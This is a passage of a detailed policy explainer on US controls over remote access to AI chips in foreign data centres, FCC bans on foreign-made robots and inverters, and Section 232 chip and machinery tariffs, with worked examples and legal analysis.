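The rule also covers computing power that reaches a restricted-country company through somebody else. A simple example is a broker in Singapore that leases 1,000 H100s and sublets them to a company in Beijing. According to Holland & Knight, BIS goes further in the preamble, which explains the rule, by including a tenant outside the restricted countries that trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it.

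### What a seller has to find out

The licence requirement depends on the seller's "knowledge", which in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS now also expects sellers of chips and servers to obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks. These must show whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

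For example, a Taiwanese company might be about to sell 2,000 H200s to a data centre in Oslo. One of the data centre's tenants is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, and the data centre does not know who owns it. Before November, the seller might have left that question to the data centre. Now the seller must find out who owns the tenant, get a licence or drop the sale.

Checking for control as well as ownership is meant to catch companies that reorganise to escape the rule. For example, a Chinese founder might move a company's headquarters from Hangzhou to Singapore and keep 60% of the shares. The company has no parent, so a test based only on headquarters would miss it, but a data centre's checks should identify the founder. Law firms disagree about whether the founder's shares would then trigger the licence requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements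 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement itself as covering companies that people in the restricted countries own or control. Most other firms describe it as depending on the headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent, which would make the founder's shares only a warning sign.

BIS can also bypass the general test by telling a company directly that it needs a licence for particular goods, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip.

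### New tenants and existing ones

Suppose a data centre operator buys 2,000 H100s for oil-industry simulations and two years later offers 900 of them (14.2 million TPP) to a Chinese carmaker. The operator then needs a licence, because BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. Whoever holds the chips must get the licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Anyone who ships covered chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

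Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that they must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the phrase to include anything above 12 million TPP. Data centres that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like losing access to new chips than paying a fine.

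### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempts computing power that tenants use only for "commercial recommender systems", because it does not see the same threat in them. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content based on users' behaviour or the features of the items. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must report to BIS the customer, the amount of computing power and the supplier's own checks.

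A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent 2,000 B200s in Norway to decide which shoes to show each shopper. If it also used them to write descriptions of the shoes, it would lose the exception. This limit is hard to enforce. Recommender systems and chatbots run on the same chips, and a provider that rents out whole servers does not normally see the tenant's programs, so in practice it has to rely on what the tenant says.

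Katten also found that the rule's text contradicts its preamble. The text exempts these systems, but under the preamble, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Courts generally give the text more weight, but Katten advises clients to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Five countries with a separate licence, and the UAE

The data-centre control applies worldwide. The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is a control on the chips themselves, so it applies whatever they are used for, and applies again if they change hands inside the country. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

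The monthly reports on which the exemption for US recipients depends must also name each party's ultimate parent, any further end users and the exact product, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). The exemption does not cover the data-centre control. The following table shows how the rules combine for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that wants to import 2,000 H200s:

| Owner | Tenants | Is a licence needed? |
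|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | Local companies | Yes, because of the destination |
| US | Local companies | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| US | A Chinese company renting 1,000 of the chips | Yes, because of the tenant |
| Malaysian | A Chinese company renting 1,000 of the chips | Yes, on both grounds |
| Chinese | Any | Yes, and BIS will probably refuse it |

A US cloud company serving Malaysian customers can import chips without waiting for BIS, while its local competitor cannot. US companies have this advantage in all five markets, but it may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by the president about restricting US companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

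The United Arab Emirates (UAE) faces looser controls than the five countries, whose applications officials judge case by case. In July 2026 BIS placed it in Country Group A:5, mostly close US allies, and approved its government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) links the approval to an AI cooperation agreement of May 2025 and to the UAE's promise of matching investment in US data centres and related infrastructure. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, but A&O Shearman reports a presumption of approval for them.

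BIS justifies the UAE's favourable terms by citing the country's commitment to preventing diversion, but also by reasons, such as military partnership, that have little to do with where chips end up. The terms apply to obtaining chips, so an approved Emirati company that rented 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company would still be subject to the worldwide data-centre control.

### The dispute over past rentals

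BIS argues in the preamble that some rental deals have needed a licence since 2023. On its reading, chips were already "for" a restricted-country company if that company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's total computing power. This test and the new threshold catch different deals:

- A data centre has 100 H100s and rents 60 to a Chinese company. That is 60% of its capacity, so the 2023 control applies, although 60 chips amount to less than 1 million TPP.
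- A data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to a Chinese company. That is only 10% of its capacity, but it comes to 15.8 million TPP, so the new control applies.

Which control applies may decide whether a company gets a licence, because companies from restricted countries usually face a presumption of denial, while BIS will judge applications under the new control on their merits.

BIS has a reasonable argument based on the word "for". If a data centre's owner buys chips and one tenant will use most of them, it is natural to say that the owner bought them for that tenant. But the 50% threshold comes from the 2026 preamble, and BIS had advised since 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review article on the threshold mocks them as retroactive. A company that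 BIS charged over a 2024 contract could argue that it lacked fair notice.

BIS still wants such companies to report themselves. Bosch, which reported its own unlicensed sales to Huawei, agreed in June 2026 to pay BIS $36 million, half the value of the shipments. Applied Materials paid $252 million in February for illegal exports to China, twice their value and the most the law allows. The cases differ in other ways, but a data-centre supplier that reports itself would probably pay a smaller penalty. It has to weigh that against confessing to something that may not have been an offence.

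### The dispute over statutory authority

Whether BIS may regulate future rentals is a separate question. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology, but it does not mention renting out computing power.

The argument that BIS lacks authority over remote access draws on the agency's own conduct. BIS gave earlier advice on cloud computing, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 law to remote access but has not passed. WilmerHale infers from this support that BIS thought it needed a change in the law.

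BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. The strongest point in its favour is that the licence requirement applies to hardware. When a seller ships chips to Oslo knowing that a Chinese company will rent them, a controlled item crosses a border, and BIS has long required licences based on an item's end use. Its old advice addressed a separate question, whether the data centre exports anything to its tenant. The 2018 law also defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. That closely fits the carmaker example, because a new tenant changes how the data centre uses its chips.

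The argument is weakest for the 90-day deadline. A data centre that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese tenant since 2024 is not shipping anything or changing what it does. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that a licence would lift. BIS clearly has the power to refuse future chips, so it could avoid the problem by threatening only that. The wording about "future export restrictions" may reflect this approach.

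A court may take a long time to settle any of this. The 2018 law exempts BIS from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal rules, so the question is more likely to reach a court when a company contests a penalty. The rule is already in force, though companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt by letting the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote access, over the internet or the cloud, to anything under its export rules. The Carnegie Endowment reports that an earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, listed in Mondaq's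 *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Industry groups and foreign governments object to such a sweeping power over an international service. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

The remote-access rule covers only foreign data centres, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. A Chinese company whose provider would need a licence to rent it 1,000 H200s in Norway could rent the same number in Virginia without triggering the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill would also bring some foreign use of US-based computing under export law.

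### What other usage controls can observe

All of these rules depend on someone knowing who is using the chips. The US government has tried or considered several ways to get that information.

One control is to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do. The Commerce Department proposed this for US providers in January 2024, and The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described it as a proposal that December. The January 2026 policy on the H200 similarly requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The remote-access rule reaches foreign data centres through their suppliers, since a data centre that does not check its customers will have trouble buying chips. A provider knows who pays, can ask for ownership records and can count the chips it assigns to each customer, but it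 usually cannot tell whether a customer is acting for somebody else.

Another control is to verify where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow response is weaker evidence of a chip's location, since a congested network also causes delay.

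The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) opposes the bill, arguing that the mechanisms are untested and may not be feasible, and that requiring them would weaken trust in US chips abroad. A perfect location check would help against smuggling, which is the concern behind the five-country licence, but not against renting, because a rented chip is where its owner said it would be.

The US government can also approve trustworthy operators in advance. BIS set up such a scheme for data centres in October 2024 (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). Three months later the AI Diffusion Rule split it into worldwide and national versions. Operators with worldwide approval had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).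 The remote-access rule abolished the scheme, and its nearest current equivalent is the list of approved companies in the UAE.

| Method | Who checks | What they can observe | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | The data centre | The customer's name, owners and number of chips | The customer's own clients, and what it computes |
| Location verification | The chip's seller or the government | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it |
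| Approved operators | BIS, mainly before the chips arrive | The operator's ownership and security | New tenants, unless the operator reports them |

Only customer checks directly address renting computing power, and they depend on companies that earn money from the customers they check. The presumption of knowledge is meant to offset that by making it riskier for sellers not to know about their customers.

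### A foreign developer with a Chinese client

Suppose a start-up in Singapore, with no Chinese owners, rents 1,000 H100s in Norway, trains a language model on them and licenses the model to a bank in Shanghai. The chips stay in Norway, where they do not need a licence. Because the start-up is the main remote user and is not a restricted-country company, the deal falls outside the 2023 control as BIS reads it.

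The remote-access rule probably applies. The start-up has access to 15.8 million TPP and provides a model to a Chinese company, which counts as indirect access under the preamble. Anyone who knew of the arrangement would need a licence to ship the chips to Norway.

The answer is less certain if the bank is one of 400 clients around the world. The preamble's wording still seems to apply, because it refers to providing models and does not require that the developer made them for the Chinese client. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out how little "merely" providing a model involves. Read literally, the wording could bring all 1,000 chips under the rule because of one subscription in Shanghai. BIS could count only the computing done for the bank, but there is no sensible way to decide which chips trained the bank's share of a model.

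Timing also matters. If the start-up finds the bank as a client only after it has finished training and stopped using the chips, nobody had the relevant knowledge during training, and the data centre is no longer supplying the start-up. If the bank uses the model through servers in Norway, the chips are still being used for a Chinese company. A start-up that owned its own data centre would be harder to classify, since the preamble describes a data centre giving remote access to a separate customer.

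The remote-access rule abolished the specific control on model weights, so the start-up may well be able to send the finished model to Shanghai without a licence, even though the data centre would have needed one to supply the computing that produced it.

Because the data centre holds the chips, it also carries much of the legal risk, but it knows about the bank only if the start-up tells it. Katten recommends contracts that ban use for companies from restricted countries and give the data centre the right to audit and terminate. A data centre that doubts it can enforce such terms may turn away any developer with Chinese clients, including those whose work falls below the threshold.

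## Bans on foreign-made robots and power equipment

The US bans on foreign-made robots and inverters apply to goods coming into the country, while the chip and data-centre rules govern American technology going to foreign users. The bans depend on the FCC's power to license devices that emit radio waves, which has little to do with trade.

### How a radio licence became an import ban

Nearly every electronic product gives off radio energy, so the FCC has long required manufacturers to show that a device will not interfere with other equipment before anyone imports or sells it. Alden writes in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* that this is normally "a routine technical certification".

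The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 created the Covered List, which at first mattered mainly to telephone and internet companies because they could not spend federal subsidies on listed equipment. In the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, Congress told the FCC to stop authorizing listed equipment, and the FCC changed its rules in November 2022. Since then a listing has worked as an import ban, because a product needs FCC authorization to enter the market. The FCC lists a product once national security agencies determine that it poses an unacceptable risk. Applicants for authorization must certify that their device is not on the list.

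An interagency body convened by the White House sent the FCC its determinations on foreign-made robots and inverters on 27 July 2026, and the FCC (2026) added both to its Covered List the next day, with immediate effect. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the FCC regards such listings as mandatory once it receives a valid determination. The FCC therefore runs the ban but does not decide whether the evidence justifies it.

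The 2019 act concerns communications equipment, but a robot lawn mower qualifies because it is online. The FCC has interpreted the act as covering equipment for networks with connections of at least 200 kilobits per second, which is probably why the agency's definition of a robot includes the same speed.

The ban does not affect sales to the federal government, according to the FCC.

### From named suppliers to whole categories

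The first entries on the list, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. An entry that names a company also covers its subsidiaries and affiliates, wherever they make the product. The FCC later added Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and several Chinese telephone carriers. In December 2025 it listed foreign-made drones and their critical components, the first time it had listed a whole category. Consumer routers followed in March 2026, and robots and inverters in July.

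Bans on named companies and bans on foreign-made products can give opposite results. Huawei could not sell a new router in the United States even if it built the router in Texas from American parts. A Taiwanese company could import its own routers freely before March but now needs an exemption. A Chinese-owned factory in Ohio could sell robots without an exemption if it bought enough of its parts in the United States, unless the FCC had also named its owner.

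A ban on a supplier is only as effective as the government's knowledge of the supplier's affiliates. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) points out that Huawei left HiSilicon, its chip-design subsidiary, off its 2023 filing of affiliates and has never updated the filing. A ban on a whole category of equipment doesn't require anyone to trace ownership, and a company can't get around it by setting up a new subsidiary.

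Listing a whole category also restricts suppliers that nobody suspects. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the category entries as neutral between countries on their face but clearly aimed at Chinese goods. The drone entry was so broad that the FCC narrowed it within two weeks, exempting drones that the Department of War had already vetted and those that met a domestic-content test. It later exempted toy drones too. The Department of War had the inverter entry narrowed after 23 days.

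### Which robots the July entry covers

The entry applies to foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices". Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* sets out the definition, which a machine must meet in full:

- It is a mobile machine capable of locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation or movement on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator, on commands or in response to sensors.
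- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It contains a sensor that can perceive its surroundings, a wired or wireless connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere.

Some machines that look alike fall on different sides of this definition:

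| Foreign-made machine | Does the entry apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with Wi-Fi | Yes | It meets every criterion |
| 3-pound robot vacuum with a 2-pound dock | Yes | The two weigh 5 pounds together |
| Robot arm on a wheeled base | Yes | The whole machine moves |
| Robot arm bolted to a factory floor | No | The definition excludes fixed robots |
| Factory cart that follows a painted line | Probably | It moves without a driver, but its connection may be too slow |
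| Factory cart that runs only on rails | No | The definition excludes rail vehicles |
| Surgical robot | No | Medical devices are excluded |
| Flying drone | No | Drones have their own entry |

An automated guided vehicle carries goods along a set route, such as a painted line, while an autonomous mobile robot plans its own path. Companies had some reason to think that a ban on "advanced" robots did not cover guided vehicles, and in early August K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) mentioned them as machines that might fall outside it. The FCC updated its guidance on 20 August. According to Crowell & Moring's article on Mondaq, guided vehicles may fall under the Covered List entry even if they follow predefined paths, because they operate at a distance from a person.

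That reading fits the text because the definition joins its abilities with "or", so a vehicle that only moves across the floor meets the first criterion even if it cannot navigate. The FCC's "may" is also fair, since an old cart with a slow radio link would not meet the last criterion. Intel was unsure enough about the vehicles in its chip plants to ask for a waiver, which it got.

Fixed arms are outside the entry because they cannot move about. The security case for the ban depends heavily on machines that can move through a building while recording, and cameras on an arm bolted to the floor cover only its own workstation. The exclusion also has a practical reason, which the FCC does not give. US factories import most of their robots, so a ban on new foreign arms would have hurt them far more than a ban on humanoids.

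But the exclusion does not closely match the risk. The ban would apply to a welding arm mounted on wheels but not to the same arm fixed in place, even though a hacker who took over a networked fixed arm could injure a worker or stop a production line.

### Older models, updates and parts

A robot model that the FCC authorized before 28 July 2026 can stay in production and on sale. Alden gives the example of the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree that many American researchers use. Sidley warns that robots already in a warehouse on 28 July do not qualify if their model had no authorization by then.

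Since December 2025, FCC rules have also barred changes to listed equipment, including minor ones that manufacturers could previously make without asking. The July entry alone would therefore have stopped companies from sending security patches to robots in American homes. A waiver issued the same day allows software and firmware updates that protect consumers, such as fixes for vulnerabilities, until at least 1 January 2029 (FCC, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions*, 2026).

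The waiver does not cover hardware changes. If a supplier stops making the camera in a 2025 robot vacuum, the manufacturer cannot fit a different one without a separate waiver. Older models will therefore tend to disappear as their parts are discontinued, even if the FCC never acts against them. The FCC could also act directly. According to Pillsbury, it has proposed ending imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved.

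Alden explains that companies and research institutions can also import up to 4,000 units of each new model for testing, evaluation or product development. The FCC has proposed cutting this limit to 40, which would hardly affect a university but would constrain a company that wanted to train robots in large numbers.

The drone entry covers eight categories of components, but the robot entry lists none, so an importer can bring in a Chinese motor or battery separately. Some chips, however, can keep the finished product off the market. Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has refused to authorize a device that contains a "logic-bearing component" (roughly, a part that processes data) from a supplier named on the list, if that supplier could not get such a device authorized itself. On 22 October the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because they contained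 HiSilicon chips.

This component rule applies wherever the device was made, but only to parts from named suppliers. A chip does not trigger it just because the chip's maker also makes foreign robots. A robot built in Ohio almost entirely from American parts could still fail because of one HiSilicon chip, if the FCC considers a robot to be telecommunications equipment, the only kind Huawei's entry covers. The FCC's decision on the dashboard camera suggests that it reads that term broadly.

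### What counts as foreign-produced

The 65% test for inverters also applies to robots. Both determinations use the Buy American standard for US government purchases. A product is domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Since the August revision, the test has not applied to some inverters. A product that passes is not on the Covered List, but it still needs ordinary FCC authorization.

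Consider a humanoid that a Texan company designs and assembles in Texas from $20,000 of parts:

| Part | Cost | Where the supplier makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and gearboxes | $9,000 | Japan |
| Frame, wiring and covers | $4,500 | United States |
| Onboard computer | $3,000 | Taiwan |
| Battery | $2,000 | South Korea |
| Cameras and other sensors | $1,500 | Germany |

The domestic share is 4,500 ÷ 20,000, or 22.5%, so the robot counts as foreign-produced. Assembling it in Texas does not raise the share, because the calculation covers only the cost of parts. Having no Chinese parts does not help either. The Department of War's own purchasing rules give credit for parts from certain partner countries, but Sidley points out that the robot entry does not use those rules.

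If the motor supplier moved production to Ohio at the same cost, the domestic share would rise to 67.5%, and the robot would pass. A new model with the same parts would fail in 2029 unless the battery also came from an American plant. That would bring the share to 77.5%. The motors could still contain Chinese magnets, because the Buy American standard is based on where a component was manufactured, not where its materials came from.

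This test is narrower than the one for routers, which treats a router as foreign if any major stage of production, including design, took place abroad. A robot designed in Shenzhen but built in Ohio, mostly from American parts, would not count as foreign.

Lawyers disagree about whether the standard's exemption for commercial off-the-shelf goods applies to the Covered List, and the answer could change all these results. The exemption waives the component test when the government buys products already on general sale. Morrison Foerster describes such goods as domestic for the purposes of the Covered List, too. On that reading, a robot assembled in Texas entirely from imported parts could pass. Alden replies that the exemption applies to "acquisitions" by the government, whereas the Covered List governs imports and sales, and wants the FCC to confirm this.

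Alden probably has the better argument. Many robots are consumer goods, and if they were exempt, the 65% test would rarely apply. An off-the-shelf product must also have already sold in substantial quantities, and a new model can hardly have done that in the United States before the FCC authorizes it. But a company could point to its sales abroad, so the question needs an official answer.

### Conditional approval

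The Texan company could still sell its humanoid if the Department of War granted it a conditional approval. A company must apply by 1 January 2028 and disclose its ownership, its supply chain, and where it designed the robot and its software. It must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for new hires, factory space in square feet and planned investment. A company officer must certify the application.

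The company then reports against its plan every quarter, and the department can withdraw the approval if the company falls short. National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters* adds that a false statement in the application could lead to withdrawal. Sidley reports that a company cannot reapply after losing its approval. Robot approvals have generally had no end date, but they last only while the company keeps to its plan and passes updated checks.

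Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* describes the first two for robots, both from September 2026. They went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, and to ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) names five more companies in October:

- Matic Robots, of California, for a floor cleaner
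- Volley Automation, of Colorado, for guided vehicles and mobile robots
- Vulcan Robotics, of New York, for a mobile robot platform
- Haystack Robotics, of Oregon, for a robot called Violet
- T-Robotics, of South Korea, for its entire class of guided vehicles

None of these seven companies is Chinese, and four are American. The 65% test seems hard to meet even for American companies, since so many of them applied. The inverter approvals went to similar companies, including GE Grid Solutions, Bloom Energy and a Spanish subsidiary of Hitachi. Further approvals followed on 30 October, and *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026) reports more in November.

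Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that 71 companies had approvals across all four categories by late November and that the average review took 24 days, down from 40. The companies have promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 jobs, an average of about $62 million and 66 jobs per company. It is too early to know how many of these promises they will keep.

### The Commerce Department's separate power

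An executive order of May 2019 gives the Commerce Department its own power to prohibit US transactions in foreign information and communications technology, or to attach conditions to them. This technology includes hardware, software and services that process or transmit data. Commerce can act if the technology comes from a company that a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and the transaction poses an undue risk. BIS administers these rules.

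The two powers can work together. Commerce banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024, and the FCC added the software to the Covered List a month later based on Commerce's finding.

The closest equivalent to the robot ban is Commerce's connected-vehicle rule of January 2025, which covers cars that communicate with outside networks. Sidley points out that the robot definition borrows from it. The cars and the robots are similar machines, with cameras, software and a network connection, but the rules treat their makers very differently:

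| | FCC entry on robots | Commerce rule on cars |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the ban | Place of manufacture and share of domestic parts | A link to China or Russia |
| When it took effect | Immediately | From model year 2027 for software and 2030 for connectivity hardware |
| German company, German factory, no Chinese or Russian technology | Banned without an approval | Allowed |
| Chinese-owned company, US factory, mostly US parts | Allowed | Generally banned |
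| Where the software comes from | Irrelevant, unless the company seeks an approval | Can decide the case |

No vehicle falls under both the robot ban and the Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, because the ban's definition of a robot excludes connected vehicles of any weight. The Commerce rule covers only vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, so neither covers a foreign self-driving heavy truck. Commerce has said it will deal with commercial vehicles separately.

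Commerce's approach is slower. It took about ten months of public notices and comments to write the car rule, and a ban that depends on ownership requires investigating ownership. The delay gave carmakers time to find other suppliers but left the risk in place for longer.

### Is the ban about security or industry?

The security argument rests on mobile robots' ability to record their surroundings, take commands over a network and move. According to the FCC, the determination warns that hostile actors could use the data they collect to "surveil Americans" and could commandeer the robots. Alden argues that requiring companies to store data in the United States would not be enough, because a foreign manufacturer could still disable a robot or direct it to attack something.

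According to K&L Gates, the determination cites several incidents. Early in 2026, a vulnerability gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots (reportedly as many as 7,000), including their live camera feeds, microphones and maps of people's homes. In September 2025, an exploit publicly reported as affecting Unitree robots allowed an attacker to take over one robot and search for others nearby. An April 2025 report described a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign-made four-legged robots that gave full control of the robots and remote access to their cameras.

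These incidents show that the danger is real, but they are weaker evidence for banning products by where they are made. Only the suspected backdoor suggests intent by the manufacturer. The other two were security flaws, which an American company could also leave in its software. A robot running software from Shenzhen can still pass the 65% test. The Unitree G1 remains on sale because the FCC approved it earlier, while a new model with better security would need an exemption. If data theft and remote takeover were the only concerns, it would make more sense to test the software and look at who controls the company, as Commerce does with cars.

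A further reason given in the determination is that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the US economy and national security. This fits the ban's design much better. If a country stops supplying spare parts, a factory cannot get them from there however secure its robots' software is, and the remedy is to produce more at home. On this view, the hiring figures and factory space in an application are evidence that a company is reducing the risk. The argument is strong for robots from China, which has already restricted exports of the magnets they use, but much weaker for a Swedish robotic lawn mower.

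Critics object that this amounts to industrial policy under a security law, and supporters of the ban largely accept that description. Alden thinks the inclusion of all foreign production suggests the Department of War "had industrial policy in mind", and welcomes this because no American company could afford to develop a cheap humanoid in competition with subsidized Chinese ones. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has praised the Covered List for producing "a surge in investment in American manufacturing". The National Law Review calls the approvals an "industrial-policy bargain", in which foreign companies get market access in return for factories.

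The dispute matters because the 2019 act allows the FCC to list products for the risk they pose, not for the jobs a ban might create. A company challenging the ban could use such statements, though the government would answer that domestic supply is itself a matter of national security.

Alden argues for acting now because few Americans own humanoids yet, so a ban would cost far less than replacing millions of them later. A ban would still be costly if American suppliers do not appear. The research company IDC projects that the rule could cut the revenue US companies expected from deploying humanoids by 58% by 2030, according to Infobae's *Intel obtuvo una excepción para seguir usando robots extranjeros en sus plantas* (2026). Infobae also mentions a distributor that has stopped importing Chinese humanoids and opened its own factory in the United States. It will probably need a conditional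 approval too, unless it can find American motors for its robots.

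## Tariffs on chips, robots and machinery

A tariff charges the importer a percentage of a product's value but leaves the product on sale, whereas a new foreign-made humanoid robot cannot be sold in the United States without an exemption. The main US tariffs on chips, drones and factory machinery are based on Section 232, which requires an investigation before the president can act.

### How a Section 232 case runs

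The commerce secretary can open a case independently or at the request of another department head or an interested party, such as a manufacturer. The Bureau of Industry and Security then has 270 days to investigate whether the imports threaten national security. This test is broad because the law tells officials to consider the link between national security and the country's economic welfare. A weak domestic industry can therefore count as a threat even if the imports themselves are harmless.

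The president has 90 days after receiving the report to decide whether to agree with it and what to do, according to *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (Ransdell, 2026). The options include tariffs, quotas (limits on the quantity imported), fees, negotiations with other governments and programmes to encourage investment in US production.

The chip case kept to this timetable. It opened on 1 April 2025, the report reached the president on 22 December, five days before the deadline, and the president acted on 14 January 2026. The robotics case opened on 2 September 2025, so its report was due around 30 May 2026. But the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) places the report's arrival within the 90 days before 28 October, which means 30 July at the earliest. The president used the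 findings despite the delay.

If the president chooses to negotiate and has no working agreement after 180 days, the law allows other measures but does not require them. The January chip proclamation also ordered talks and threatened wider tariffs. Its 180 days ended on 13 July, and the president has not imposed the wider tariffs.

### How a tariff differs from a ban

Suppose a US factory can buy an imported machine for $100,000 or an American one for $112,000. A 15% tariff raises the price of the import to $115,000, so the factory probably buys American. If the American machine costs $130,000, the factory still imports and the Treasury collects $15,000. A ban would have forced the factory to pay $130,000 or do without the machine.

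A tariff is therefore easier on buyers when domestic alternatives are poor, but it does little about a machine that is dangerous in itself. A 15% tariff does not make a robot with a hidden backdoor any safer. Tariffs make more sense as a way to reduce dependence on imports, provided the higher price leads companies to build factories domestically.

A tariff is also easier to bargain with, because a government can lower the rate for one country or one company. On 15 January 2026, the day the chip tariff took effect, the United States and Taiwan reached a trade agreement that offered lower tariffs to Taiwanese chipmakers that expand in the United States. In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion there, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly threatened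 tariffs of up to 100% if too little of Taiwan's chip production moved. The US government would find it awkward to trade away a Covered List entry, which rests on a finding that the product poses an unacceptable risk.

### The 25% tariff on a few chips

The chip tariff is 25%, but it applies to very few chips. The White House proclamation defines them by TPP and by the speed at which they exchange data with their memory. A chip must fall into one of two bands:

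- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Does the tariff apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No, its memory is too slow |
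| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, it is too powerful |

The tariff also covers computers and circuit boards that contain one of these chips, if they fall under one of three customs codes for computers and their parts.

Even an H200 is often exempt from the tariff, which does not apply to chips for US data centres, repairs, research and development, start-ups, the public sector, consumer electronics, or civilian industrial uses such as factory robots. The commerce secretary can exempt other uses.

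The data-centre exemption is narrow, because an annex defines a US data centre as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. At about 10 kilowatts a server, that is enough for some 80,000 chips. A bank that imports 200 H200s for its own server room is far below the threshold. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips cost $6 million and the tariff adds $1.5 million, unless the bank can describe its work as research and development. It may well be able to, since the definition of research and development includes applying knowledge systematically to produce useful services or methods.

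The exemption is still in place, though its future is uncertain. The proclamation asked the commerce secretary to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could reconsider the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) found in late August that the government had not published this report. A week later, Lutnick promised a "targeted" and "thoughtful" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and those that do not should expect tariffs (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

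Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, that removing the exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association has an interest in a high figure. The estimate also makes sense only if the government widens the bands, because the biggest data centres now mostly buy chips more powerful than the H200, and those already enter free of this tariff.

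### How an import tariff collects money on exports to China

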